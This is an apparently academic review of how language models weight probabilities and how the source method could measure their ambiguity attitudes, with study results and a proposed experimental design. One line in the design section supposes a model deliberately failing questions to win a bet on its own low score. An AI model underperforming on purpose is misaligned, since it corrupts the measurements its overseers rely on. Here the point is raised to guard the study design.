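The result for losses may partly reflect misreading, since a curve fitted to a model's mistakes can look like probability weighting. To answer correctly, a model must rank a certain loss of $82.29 above the gamble and a certain loss of $100 below it. Ross and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable than GPT-4 with losses and sometimes chose against its own stated strategy. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports that GPT-4o, given the same kind of list, often misjudged the size of sure amounts when the expected value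 was negative.

In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a different method to study GPT-4 Turbo, as well as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used three price lists, two with gains only and one with losses, following a design the economists Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen used in Vietnam. The weighting function was Prelec's with β fixed at 1, so an α below 1 means the model overweights rare events. Each switching point rules out some combinations of α and utility curvature, and the estimate is the midpoint of the range that remains. The table gives the mean α over 300 runs per model and the weights it implies.

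| | Mean α | w(0.1) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.182 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.876 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.761 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Human sample | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Claude 3 Opus came close to the human sample, while GPT-4 Turbo gave rare events too little weight. This conflicts with the result from Ross and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 Turbo weighted probabilities linearly for gains. The estimates also changed when Jia and colleagues added a random sex, age, education, marital status and living area to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's α fell to 0.85 and Gemini's rose to 1.22, so the distortion reversed in both models. The models may have been answering as the person described, which would make it hard to tell which curve is the model's own.

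The published figures also need some caution. The same table lists a standard deviation of 0.26 for Claude's α and a range of 0.56 to 0.81, but values within that range cannot have a standard deviation that large.

### GPT-4o and Qwen3

Later studies found less distortion. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* asked GPT-4o directly for its certainty equivalents in 15 runs. Its answers equalled or nearly equalled the expected value for nearly all of the 56 lotteries from the 1992 study, which include chances as small as 1%. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the 1992 paper reports the human medians for these lotteries, and a model that repeated them would have shown the same distortion as people.

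The researchers then fitted the 1992 formulas to GPT-4o's answers on a second set of lotteries, which mixed gains with losses. They could not distinguish the weighting parameters from 1, even though the fitting procedure started from the human values of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The loss aversion parameter was also indistinguishable from 1, and the only departure from risk neutrality was a slight curvature in the value function for gains. However, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to think step by step before naming an amount, which encourages it to calculate.

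*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used choices instead. It mainly tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that can reason before answering or skip that step. Each choice was between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a lottery that paid a prize with a probability between 30% and 70%, and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected value was within 15% of the sure amount. There were 320 different choices, from four sure amounts, eight probabilities and ten gaps in expected value. With thinking switched on, the fitted two-parameter Prelec curve was close to the diagonal, and the utility exponent was close to 1.

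The range of probabilities is too narrow to show whether Qwen3-4B overweights unlikely gains. At 30%, people are also nearly accurate, since a γ of 0.61 gives a weight of 0.32. The fit does show that the model doesn't share the human underweighting of fairly likely gains. At 70%, the same γ gives a weight of only 0.53, and someone with that weight and linear utility would refuse every 70% lottery in the design, including those worth 15% more on average than the sure amount.

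Tak and colleagues restricted their main estimates to models that think, because the others often failed basic tests of rational choice. A weighting function describes how an agent ranks lotteries, and it means little if the agent has no stable ranking. They tested four requirements:

- **Completeness:** the model picks the same option whichever comes first.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences don't run in a circle.
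- **Continuity:** as the chance of the better prize rises, it switches from the sure amount to the lottery only once.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't reverse its choice.

Models that could think complied more often on these tests. When models answered without thinking, the share of lotteries they accepted often barely changed as the lotteries' expected value rose. Fitting α and β to such answers would still produce estimates, but they would reflect noise.

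The use of independence in this screening is open to objection. An agent that weights probabilities as people do will sometimes violate independence, because mixing in a third lottery moves the probabilities to a different part of the weighting curve. A low independence score could therefore come from random answers or from human-like weighting. The flat responses to expected value are the better reason to exclude these models.

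### Stated odds and past outcomes

The broadest comparison is *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik. It tests 20 language models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 360 people in the United States on the same lotteries. In one condition the prompt states the odds, and in the other it shows each option as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from the same odds.

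The second condition matters because people's weighting seems to depend on how they learn about a risk. They tend to overweight a rare event when they read its probability and underweight it when they know it only from experience, an effect that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues described in 2004. Small samples partly explain the underweighting. If a prize has a 10% chance, about one in eight histories of 20 payoffs will not include it, so someone who relies on the history may ignore it. A single γ cannot describe both kinds of choice, and an agent may well learn about risks from records of past outcomes more often than from stated odds.

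All the questions came from three pairs of lotteries, each with a gain version and a loss version. The table shows the gain versions, which option in each has the higher expected value, and which one an agent with the 1992 median parameters would choose.

| Option A | Option B | Higher expected value | Choice at the 1992 medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A ($33.00 against $32.64) | A |
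| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A ($4,000 against $3,500) | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B ($0.80 against $0.70) | A |

The versions with losses reverse every choice in the table. Human-like weighting and expected value therefore predict different choices in two of the three pairs. The researchers combined these pairs with the eight histories for each version, both orders of the options and three kinds of answer (the choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation). This made 324 questions, and every model answered each one ten times.

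The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that always maximises expected value. For the conversational models, which answer without that kind of reasoning, the correlation was less than 0.5. Choices correlated at more than 0.8 between models in the same group, and typically at 0.6 or less between models in different groups. Neither group chose much like the human subjects, and the reasoning models were less human-like than the conversational ones. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human subjects most closely, with a correlation of 0.42.

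Developers of open models release several versions of them, which helped the researchers locate the source of the split. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics followed expected value far more closely than the chat version, and the same held for Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. The researchers also tested Olmo 3 after successive stages of post-training. The later stages, which train the model on preferences between answers and then on tasks with checkable results, had no systematic effect. The researchers suggest that the two groups may separate in the first stage, when a model learns from worked examples.

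Histories moved every leading model away from expected value and towards the human answers. The shift was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People instead followed expected value more closely when they saw histories.

If histories make an agent underweight rare events, as in the human reversal, the fitted value of γ should rise above 1. The next table shows γ from the paper's main specification and, in brackets, from an alternative that keeps the loss aversion parameter λ. Both use the 1992 weighting function, with a single γ for both gains and losses.

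| | γ, stated odds | γ, histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 (1.16) | 0.99 (0.94) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 (0.86) | 1.00 (0.92) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 (0.83) | 0.99 (1.24) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 (0.83) | 0.98 (2.10) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.82 (0.84) | 0.72 (2.51) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 (0.94) | 0.82 (0.67) |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 (1.30) | 0.74 (0.64) |
| People | 0.79 (0.13) | 0.92 (0.83) |

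The estimates for stated odds are too fragile to compare. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* observes that the human γ of 0.79 is similar to that of most models, but the 95% confidence interval for the human γ runs from 0.01 to 2.21. The problem arises because different parameter values can predict the same choices in the three pairs of lotteries. GPT-5.1, for example, almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. The formula favours those options with no distortion, with a γ of 0.81 and a utility exponent of 0.87, or with a γ of 1.16 and an exponent of 1.33. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1's γ, 1.14 to 1.22, doesn't contain the main estimate.

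The histories identify γ better for the reasoning models, because the observed frequencies vary from one history to the next. In the main specification, the confidence intervals for γ in all three models lie between 0.96 and 1.04, which is the paper's best evidence of linear weighting. However, Gemini's estimate rises to 1.24 in the alternative specification. For the conversational models, the formula fits histories poorly, and DeepSeek Chat's γ rises from 0.72 to 2.51 when the specification changes. Whether these models underweight rare events in a history, as people do, is still unknown.

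### The models of late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a weighting function, w(p), for the frontier models of late 2026. Several recent papers measure risk attitudes in models newer than GPT-5.1, but their designs or analyses leave out w(p).

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, fitted prospect theory to nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. All their gambles had even odds, and the fits had no weighting parameter. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, among others. They also used only even odds, which they name as a limitation. GPT-5.6 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 9.49 tokens, which they treat as risk neutral because the sure amounts on offer rose in steps of one token. An agent with the median human parameters from 1992 would value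 it at about 7.5. So GPT-5.6 can't have the human w(0.5) of 0.42 unless its utility curves upwards enough to offset it. The test doesn't constrain its weights for other probabilities, such as 1% or 90%.

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* comes closest to having the necessary data. Its 54 models, released up to July 2026, faced lotteries with chances of 1%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 80%. The paper only averages the answers, but someone could fit a curve to them. The 1% lotteries would be the weak point, because they could show that a model overweights a 1% chance but not by how much. For a 1% chance of $10 million, the sure amounts offered instead stop at $120,000, just above the expected value of $100,000. An agent with the 1992 medians would value that lottery at about $370,000 and turn down every sure amount on the list.

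### No distortion, or arithmetic?

A γ of 1 describes a model's choices but doesn't explain them. The model may respond to probabilities in proportion to their size, or it may calculate expected values whenever the prompt supplies the numbers and pick the option with the larger one. Both accounts predict the same answers to a standard price list. They differ when the model can't calculate, for instance when a leaflet calls a side effect "rare" and gives no figure. A model that responds in proportion would still treat a small risk as small, but one that relies on arithmetic would need some other rule, which can't be inferred from its lottery choices.

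Most of the evidence suggests that models weight probabilities linearly because they calculate expected value. Tak and colleagues found that when Qwen3 models answered without thinking, their choices often barely changed with expected value. If linear weighting were built in, those choices should have been noisier but still clearly sensitive to it. The effect of mathematical training in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also fits this account. So does the strong preference that Tak and colleagues found for an urn with known odds over one with unknown odds, since the second urn gives the model no probability to multiply. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are steadier and closer to risk neutral because they more often decide by calculating expected value.

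When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, the fitted curve gave even high probabilities a low weight. In their illustration, the model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user asked it to act afraid. The fitted curve makes this look like a change in how the model perceives probability, but the model calculates the expected value as before and chooses against it.

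Some findings fit less well with the idea that calculation drives the result. The reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* had a γ near 1 even when they saw histories of payoffs without being told the odds, although averaging a list of payoffs is also arithmetic. The same paper found that models were often further from expected value when asked for a brief mathematical explanation than when asked for one sentence. However, the prompt asks for the choice and the explanation together, and a model that writes its choice first can't base it on the calculation that follows.

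Expected value doesn't fully explain the models' choices either. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested usually took the sure amount, accepting the gamble in only 11% to 38% of trials. Expected value gives no reason to prefer one option over the other in these trials, so the models seem to be mildly cautious, mainly when the expected values are equal.

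The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, because people's weighting may reflect effort rather than preference. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) traces it to the difficulty of comparing a lottery with sure amounts, which pulls answers towards the middle of the list of options. Suppose someone with linear utility should value a 10% chance of $100 at $10, but finds the comparison hard and settles on $20. Her answer implies w(0.1) = 0.20, so she seems to overweight a small chance. If she is instead asked which chance of $100 is as good as a sure $10, the accurate answer is 10%, but the same pull might take her to 20%. That implies w(0.2) = 0.10, so she now seems to underweight a small chance. The paper predicts this reversal, and notes that the fourfold pattern is much weaker when people choose directly between options than when they put a value on them.

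If this is right, a model that can make the comparison easily could have a straight curve even if its preferences were the same as people's. None of the studies above that fitted w(p) to a language model measured both the matching probability and the matching amount. Measuring both would be an easy way to test whether a curve like that of Claude 3 Opus, which looked human on one kind of list, has the same shape on the other.

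## Can the source method measure a language model's ambiguity attitudes?

A weighting function turns a stated probability into a weight, so it can't be applied directly to an event whose probability hasn't been stated. The source method infers an agent's probabilities for such events from its own bets, then estimates a separate weighting function for that kind of event. It should work on a language model, as long as the model bets as if it held reasonably coherent beliefs. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a measurement. The nearest work is probably *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of how closely choices follow Savage's theory that uses language models as an example. Tak and colleagues tested models with Ellsberg's urns, and most of the models nearly always chose the known urn. Such tests show the direction of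 a model's ambiguity attitude but not its size.

### One weighting function for each source

A source of uncertainty is a group of events produced by the same mechanism, such as the draws from one urn or the temperatures in one city. *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) starts from a pattern in Ellsberg's example. People will swap a bet on red for a bet on black within either urn, but they won't swap a bet on the known urn for one on the unknown urn. They therefore behave as if they had ordinary probabilities within each urn, and only their willingness to bet on a given probability differs between the urns.

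The first step is to find events that the agent treats as equally likely. Suppose the source is the highest temperature in Oslo on a day next month, and a winning bet pays $100. If the agent is indifferent between betting on "below 12°C" and on "12°C or above", it gives each event a probability of 50%. If it then splits the lower range at 9°C and the upper range at 15°C into equally likely parts, there are four events with a probability of 25% each. The agent never has to state these probabilities, and they may differ from the frequencies in weather records.

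The researcher then finds the certainty equivalents of bets on these events. A bet that pays x if event E happens, and otherwise nothing, is worth w_S(P(E)) × u(x), where P(E) is the probability inferred from the agent's bets and w_S is the weighting function for this source. Suppose an agent has linear utility and its bets imply a 75% probability of "below 15°C". If it values a bet that pays $100 on that event at $50, its w_S(0.75) is 0.50. If it values a lottery with a known 75% chance of $100 at $57, its w(0.75) is 0.57. The ambiguity attitude is the difference between the two functions. The agent values the temperature bet at $25 less than its expected value of $75, $18 because it underweights a known 75% chance and $7 because the odds are unknown.

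Abdellaoui and colleagues first tried the method with 67 students, using two urns of eight balls each. The known urn held one ball of each of eight colours, and the unknown urn held the same colours in unknown proportions. When a bet paid out on seven of the eight colours, the median weight was 0.94 for the known urn and 0.82 for the unknown one. When it paid out on only one colour, the median weight was 0.19 for both. Utility curvature was the same for both urns, which supports attributing the difference to the weighting functions.

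They summarise each function by the straight line that fits it best. Insensitivity is one minus the line's slope, and it was 0.19 for the known urn and 0.31 for the unknown one. Pessimism is twice the distance by which the line passes below the diagonal at 50%, and it was −0.08 for the known urn and 0.04 for the unknown one. Not knowing the odds added 0.12 to each measure.

In a second experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 62 students to bet on the French share index, the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote country. They checked the inferred probabilities by having the students split the middle half of each range again. In the Oslo example, an agent that splits the range from 9°C to 15°C should choose 12°C again. The answers were consistent except for the remote country's temperature when the stakes were hypothetical. This exception is a slight concern for language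 models, whose stakes are always hypothetical, but the inconsistency was barely significant and appeared in only one of many tests.

### What source theory assumes

Researchers used the method for years without a full theory behind it. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Source Theory*, supplied one. In plain words, it assumes the following:

- The agent can rank any two bets, and its rankings never run in a circle.
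- Raising the prize on an event that matters to the agent makes a bet better.
- If, for every amount of money, the agent would rather bet that option A pays at least that much than that option B does, it prefers A.
- In a bet with two prizes, the weight of the event that carries the better prize does not depend on how large the prizes are.
- The agent values at least three prizes differently, and events can be split as finely as necessary.
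- Within one source, only the probabilities of the prizes matter, so two bets that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities are equally good.

The last assumption lets a single curve describe a whole source, and it fails if the source is badly chosen. A language model's training data may include a lot of text about one company and almost none about another. If the model bets more readily on the first company at the same probability, "share prices" is too broad to be one source, and the researcher should measure the companies separately.

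The theory also defines ambiguity aversion exactly. An agent prefers known odds to a source if, whenever a bet on an event from that source is as good as a known chance p, a bet against the event is no better than a known chance of 1 − p. Someone who finds a bet on either colour from Ellsberg's unknown urn only as good as a 40% chance meets this definition, because betting against one colour means betting on the other, and 40% is less than 60%.

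### Matching probabilities

Certainty equivalents depend on utility, which the researcher then has to estimate. A matching probability avoids that step. It is the known probability m at which an agent is indifferent between a lottery and a bet on an event with the same prize. Let W(E) be the weight of event E and let the prize be $100. The bet is worth W(E) × u(100) + (1 − W(E)) × u(0), and the lottery is worth w(m) × u(100) + (1 − w(m)) × u(0). The two are equal only if W(E) = w(m), so utility drops out. In the source method W(E) is w_S(P(E)), which gives

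w(m) = w_S(P(E)).

An agent that treats unknown odds like known ones applies the same weighting function to both, so its matching probability m equals P(E) however much it distorts probabilities. With the 1992 median γ of 0.61, such an agent gives a weight of 0.42 to both a 50% lottery and red from the unknown urn, so its matching probability is 50%. An agent with the same γ that gives red a weight of only 0.37 has a matching probability of 40%, because w(0.4) is 0.37. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* contains a theorem that matching probabilities capture ambiguity attitudes in this way.

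Risk attitudes still have some effect on matching probabilities, though. Gutierrez and Kemel (2024) point out in *Measuring natural source dependence* that the same gap in matching probability can have a different value for people with different risk attitudes. If an agent with a straight weighting function also gives red a weight of 0.37, its matching probability is 37% instead of 40%. This matters when comparing people to reasoning models, which seem to have nearly straight weighting functions. Matching probabilities can show that one agent is neutral towards ambiguity and another is not, but a difference of a few points between two ambiguity-averse agents is hard to interpret.

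### Two indices from six bets

A single matching probability is weak evidence of someone's attitude to ambiguity. In an example from Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, someone finds $10 if it rains tomorrow as good as a 40% chance of $10. She may dislike ambiguity, like it or be neutral, depending on how likely she thinks rain is. Asking her for that probability may not settle the question. Gutierrez and Kemel warn that stated probabilities often don't add up as probabilities should, and that this may itself reflect an attitude to ambiguity.

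A method that Aurélien Baillon and others published in 2018 instead adds a bet against rain, as Ellsberg offered a bet on black. If her matching probabilities for the two bets are 40% and 46%, they sum to 14 points less than 100%, and that gap measures her dislike of ambiguity, whatever she believes about the weather.

The full method uses three events, exactly one of which will happen, and the three pairs that they form. Let m_s be the mean matching probability of the single events and m_c that of the pairs. The ambiguity aversion index and the insensitivity index are

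b = 1 − m_c − m_s and a = 3 × (1/3 − (m_c − m_s)).

The probabilities of the three single events always add up to 1, and those of the three pairs to 2. A neutral agent therefore has an m_s of 1/3 and an m_c of 2/3, and both indices are zero. The table shows two agents that disagree about the weather but have the same attitude to ambiguity. For both, the matching probability is 0.04 plus 0.78 times the believed probability.

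| Temperature change from one day to the next | First agent's belief | Matching probability | Second agent's belief | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by more than 2°C | 20% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Stays within 2°C | 50% | 43% | 40% | 35% |
| Rises by more than 2°C | 30% | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| Falls, or stays within 2°C | 70% | 59% | 80% | 66% |
| Falls or rises by more than 2°C | 50% | 43% | 60% | 51% |
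| Rises, or stays within 2°C | 80% | 66% | 60% | 51% |

Both agents have m_s = 0.30 and m_c = 0.56, so b = 1 − 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.14 and a = 3 × (0.333 − 0.26) = 0.22. The b of 0.14 is the combined shortfall on a bet for an event and a bet against it, or 7 points per bet. The a of 0.22 means that the agents' response to likelihood is 22% weaker than normal. A pair of events is on average 33 points more likely than a single event, but its matching probability is only 26 points higher. An agent with an a of 1 would treat single events and pairs alike.

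Beliefs cancel exactly here because the matching probability rises in a straight line with belief. If the relationship is curved, they cancel only approximately, which is one reason to avoid events that are almost certain or almost impossible. *Belief hedges* (2021) develops the general theory of how unknown beliefs about a suitable set of events cancel, and shows that the resulting indices are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity. The indices require much weaker assumptions than source theory does. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity* (Henkel, 2022), it is mainly enough that the agent can rank all the bets, that its rankings don't run in a circle, that it prefers better prizes, and that every event has a matching probability.

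The values measured in humans vary a good deal with the people tested and the source of uncertainty. Gao and colleagues tested 127 physicians and 130 other people in the United States in April 2020, and Henkel tested mostly students in Germany. The ranges for Henkel's students come from two ways of dividing the temperature changes into three events.

| People | Source | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Dow Jones share index | 0.17 | 0.81 |
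| Other Americans | Dow Jones share index | 0.13 | 1.05 |
| Physicians | New COVID-19 cases | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Other Americans | New COVID-19 cases | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Students | Temperature, four days ahead | −0.13 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Students | Temperature, eight weeks ahead | −0.14 to −0.11 | 0.66 to 0.67 |

The Americans were mildly averse to ambiguity and the students mildly fond of it, but insensitivity was large in every group. Insensitivity also seems to matter more than aversion outside the laboratory. In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, people with greater insensitivity (a higher a) were less likely to own shares or a private business, while aversion (b) was only weakly related to owning shares.

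Economists disagree about what *a* measures. Henkel found that *a* rose when the weather lay further in the future, and that it correlated at 0.40 to 0.54 with the width of the probability intervals his students gave. Both findings fit theories in which an agent considers many possible probabilities at once and responds weakly to any one of them. Gao and colleagues also connect *a* with limited cognitive capacity. Careless answers could also raise *a*, because they pull all six matching probabilities towards the same value. This may partly explain why *a* reached 1.05 in an online panel.

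### A design for language models

The events should occur after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may have memorized how the Dow Jones closed, and the bet is no longer ambiguous. Ideally, the events should also still be in the future when the experiment is run. If the outcome is already public, the model's choices may reflect suspicion that the researcher knows it, which can look like ambiguity aversion. The prompt should state today's date, and the model should not have web search unless every bet comes with the same search results.

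Four sources would cover a useful range:

- An urn with balls of three colours in unknown proportions. Symmetry suggests a probability of one third for each colour, so the three single matching probabilities should be equal. As with lotteries, unusual details help to avoid memorised answers.
- The weather, divided as in the table above. Nobody has withheld information about it, which reduces the scope for suspicion.
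- A share index. Gao and colleagues used a daily fall of more than 3.5%, a rise of more than 3%, and anything in between. That made sense in April 2020, but in a calm market the middle event is almost certain and the range should be narrower.
- The model's own correctness. The three events could be that it answers up to 15, 16 to 22, or at least 23 of 30 hard questions correctly. The researcher should record the answers before offering the bets, because a model that has bet on a low score could earn the prize by failing on purpose.

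Henkel's comparison of weather four days ahead with weather eight weeks ahead would be a good test of whether the indices respond to ambiguity at all. Without a current weather report, a language model has hardly more information about the near date than about the far one, so the prompt for the near date would have to include a forecast.

For each of the six events, the model chooses between the bet and a lottery with the same prize, whose chance of winning rises from row to row. Henkel used steps of 5 percentage points and took the midpoint between the rows where a student switched, so each matching probability could be wrong by up to 2.5 points. In the worst case, that changes b by 0.05 and a by 0.15, because the formula for a triples the error in the gap between m_c and m_s. Steps of one point reduce these limits to 0.01 and 0.03. Each row should go into a fresh context, with the two options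 shown in both orders. Even with the coarse steps, 21 rows, six events, two orders and 20 repetitions require 5,040 short answers per source. Finding the approximate switching point first and then using small steps around it is more efficient.

Random answers can look like insensitivity. Suppose a model has no ambiguity attitude but chooses between the two options at random, with equal probability, in 10% of its answers. Suppose also that the researcher estimates each matching probability from the share of all rows in which the model takes the bet. The estimates move a tenth of the way towards 50%, so m_s becomes 0.35 and m_c becomes 0.65, which gives b = 0 and a = 0.10. The researcher can avoid this problem by fitting a logistic curve and using the point where the model chooses each option half the time, because the random answers flatten the curve but don't move that point.

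A model's choices may also depend on how a bet is worded. The simplest control is to run the same six bets on an urn whose contents the prompt states, for example 20 red, 50 blue and 30 green balls. A model that reads these odds correctly should score zero on both b and a. Any other result comes from the wording, the order of the options or poor arithmetic, and the researcher should account for it before attributing anything to ambiguity.

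The answers to the six bets can also be checked for consistency. A bet on a pair of events wins whenever a bet on either event does, so its matching probability should be at least as high, which gives six comparisons for each source. If the index a is above 1, the pairs have a lower average matching probability than the single events, which hardly any theory of choice can explain. Henkel excluded nine of 126 people because this happened in more than one of the four parts of his experiment. Gao and colleagues repeated one bet from each source and found no significant difference between the first and second answers. A researcher testing a language model can repeat all six bets in different wordings, and divide the same source into three events in a different way, to check that the indices barely change.

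### Are a model's beliefs coherent?

The six bets cancel out the agent's beliefs only if its probabilities are additive. A language model that answers each question in a fresh context may estimate each probability anew, and nothing makes those estimates consistent. Suppose it estimates 0.367 for each single event and 0.667 for each pair, and bets according to those estimates. It is neutral toward ambiguity, but its probabilities for the three single events add up to 1.10 instead of 1. The formulas give b = 1 − 0.667 − 0.367 = −0.03 and a = 3 × (0.333 − 0.300) = 0.10. The model appears slightly ambiguity-seeking and somewhat insensitive only because its estimates are incoherent.

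Models from 2024 often made larger errors than this. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) used GPT-4o to help write 517 claims of uncertain truth, each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. They asked seven models how likely each statement was to be true. GPT-4o, which they tested on 100 of the claims, was among the best, but its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of pairs. It rated the narrower claim as less likely than the original in only 66% of pairs, and the broader claim as more likely in 74%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the 59% only to 56%, and calculating the estimates from token probabilities lowered it only to 58%.

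If all three pairs of an event and its complement missed by 10 points in the same direction, b would be wrong by 0.10, almost as much as the average aversion of the Americans in the table. If the errors went in both directions, they would partly cancel. Freedman and Toni report the size of the errors but not their direction, so the likely effect on b is unclear. The test was also harder than six bets on the weather would be, because many of the claims were loose, such as one that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ, whereas temperature ranges are easy to add up. The test also required a strict difference, so it counted equal ratings for a claim and its narrower version as a failure.

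Newer models still give incoherent probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of children with a fever or persistent crying. One test compared a model's overall probability that a patient was ill with its probabilities in more specific cases. If a model gives a patient a 50% chance of a high glucose reading, and a 40% chance of illness with such a reading and 10% without it, its overall probability of illness should be 25%. The models' errors on this test were typically far larger than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best.

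### Do stated beliefs guide choices?

The source method uses only choices, so incoherent probability statements would matter little if they did not affect a model's bets. Yamin and colleagues also tested the link between statements and choices, using 200 patients per task and five repetitions. In one context a model stated the probability that the patient was ill, and in another it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or declined to decide.

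If a model's stated probability contains everything it knows about the patient, its decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, so the decisions drew on information that the stated probabilities left out. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting illness only slightly for most models, by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Risk attitudes can't explain the failures, because the test doesn't assume a particular utility function and holds for agents that follow prospect theory.

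The other test was whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were consistent with decisions that never moved the wrong way, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task failed outright. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found a similar link in three other tasks, where models chose more cautiously as "contextual belief" (the paper's term) increased.

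Stated probabilities are therefore a good but incomplete guide to what strong models do. This suggests that incoherent estimates will carry over into choices, which would be a problem for the six bets. The risk is probably greatest with reasoning models, which can write down an estimate for the event and then compare it with the lottery's stated chance.

Choices can also change when beliefs do not. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images unrelated to the payoffs, then asked them to choose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly affected the stated probability that the risky asset was good. A similar effect on the six bets would probably raise all the matching probabilities together, which would lower b and leave a much the same. The effect of a cheerful news report in the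 prompt could then be mistaken for ambiguity seeking. The control urn should therefore be presented with the same surrounding text as the ambiguous bets.

A more basic doubt is whether language models have beliefs at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three common ways of measuring a model's confidence: asking it for a number, counting how often it repeats an answer, and reading the probability it assigns to a token such as "True". They think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive and doubt that any of these methods tracks them reliably. The source method doesn't require the model to have beliefs, only that its bets be consistent with one another. Baillon and colleagues allow the probabilities in their theory to be purely a mathematical device, and describe them as the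 beliefs of a "Bayesian twin", an imaginary agent that is neutral towards ambiguity.

### Telling incoherence from attitude

The most direct way to check for incoherence is to ask the model for the probabilities of the same six events, again in fresh contexts, and put the answers into the same formulas. In the example above, the stated probabilities would give −0.03 and 0.10, the same as the bets, so there would be no reason to attribute either number to ambiguity. If the bets instead gave a b of 0.14 while the stated probabilities gave −0.03, incoherent probabilities could not explain the aversion. Even then, subtracting one set of indices from the other automatically would be unwise because, as Gutierrez and Kemel's warning implies, a model may state lower probabilities when it is unsure, and the subtraction would then remove part of the attitude.

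A researcher could also make the estimates coherent before the betting starts. Henkel required his students' probabilities for the three single events to add up to 100%. A researcher could ask a model to do the same and include its answers in the prompt for every bet. Any remaining b or a could then no longer come from estimates that fail to add up. But the model might treat a number in the prompt as known odds and compare it with the lottery's, which would remove the ambiguity along with the incoherence. It would be best to run the bets both with and without the estimates. If b stays near 0.14 in both versions and near zero for the control urn, ambiguity aversion is the most likely explanation. If b disappears once the estimates are in the prompt, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped making errors or may have stopped treating the odds as unknown.

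## What is known about ambiguity attitudes in trained agents?

Researchers know very little about ambiguity attitudes in trained agents. They have built small agents that avoid or seek the unknown by design. In two experiments published in 2026, most of the language models tested chose the Ellsberg urn with known proportions nearly every time. But ambiguity aversion is one of several explanations for that choice, and neither experiment rules out all the others.

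### Agents trained to avoid or seek the unknown

In one line of work, designers choose the agent's ambiguity attitude. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) starts from meta-training, which means training one agent with a memory on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to each new one. Every task has a hidden feature, such as the mix of marbles in an urn. The agent that earns the most reward on average is called Bayes-optimal. It behaves as if it assigned a probability to each possible value of the hidden feature, updated those probabilities with every observation and maximised expected reward.

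A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards ambiguity. Suppose its training includes Ellsberg's two urns, and the unknown urn gets a new random mix each time, with half the balls red on average. A single bet on red then wins half the time with either urn, so the agent learns to value them equally. If it could draw several times from the same urns, it would try the unknown one first, because that urn might be mostly red and the agent could switch if it wasn't.

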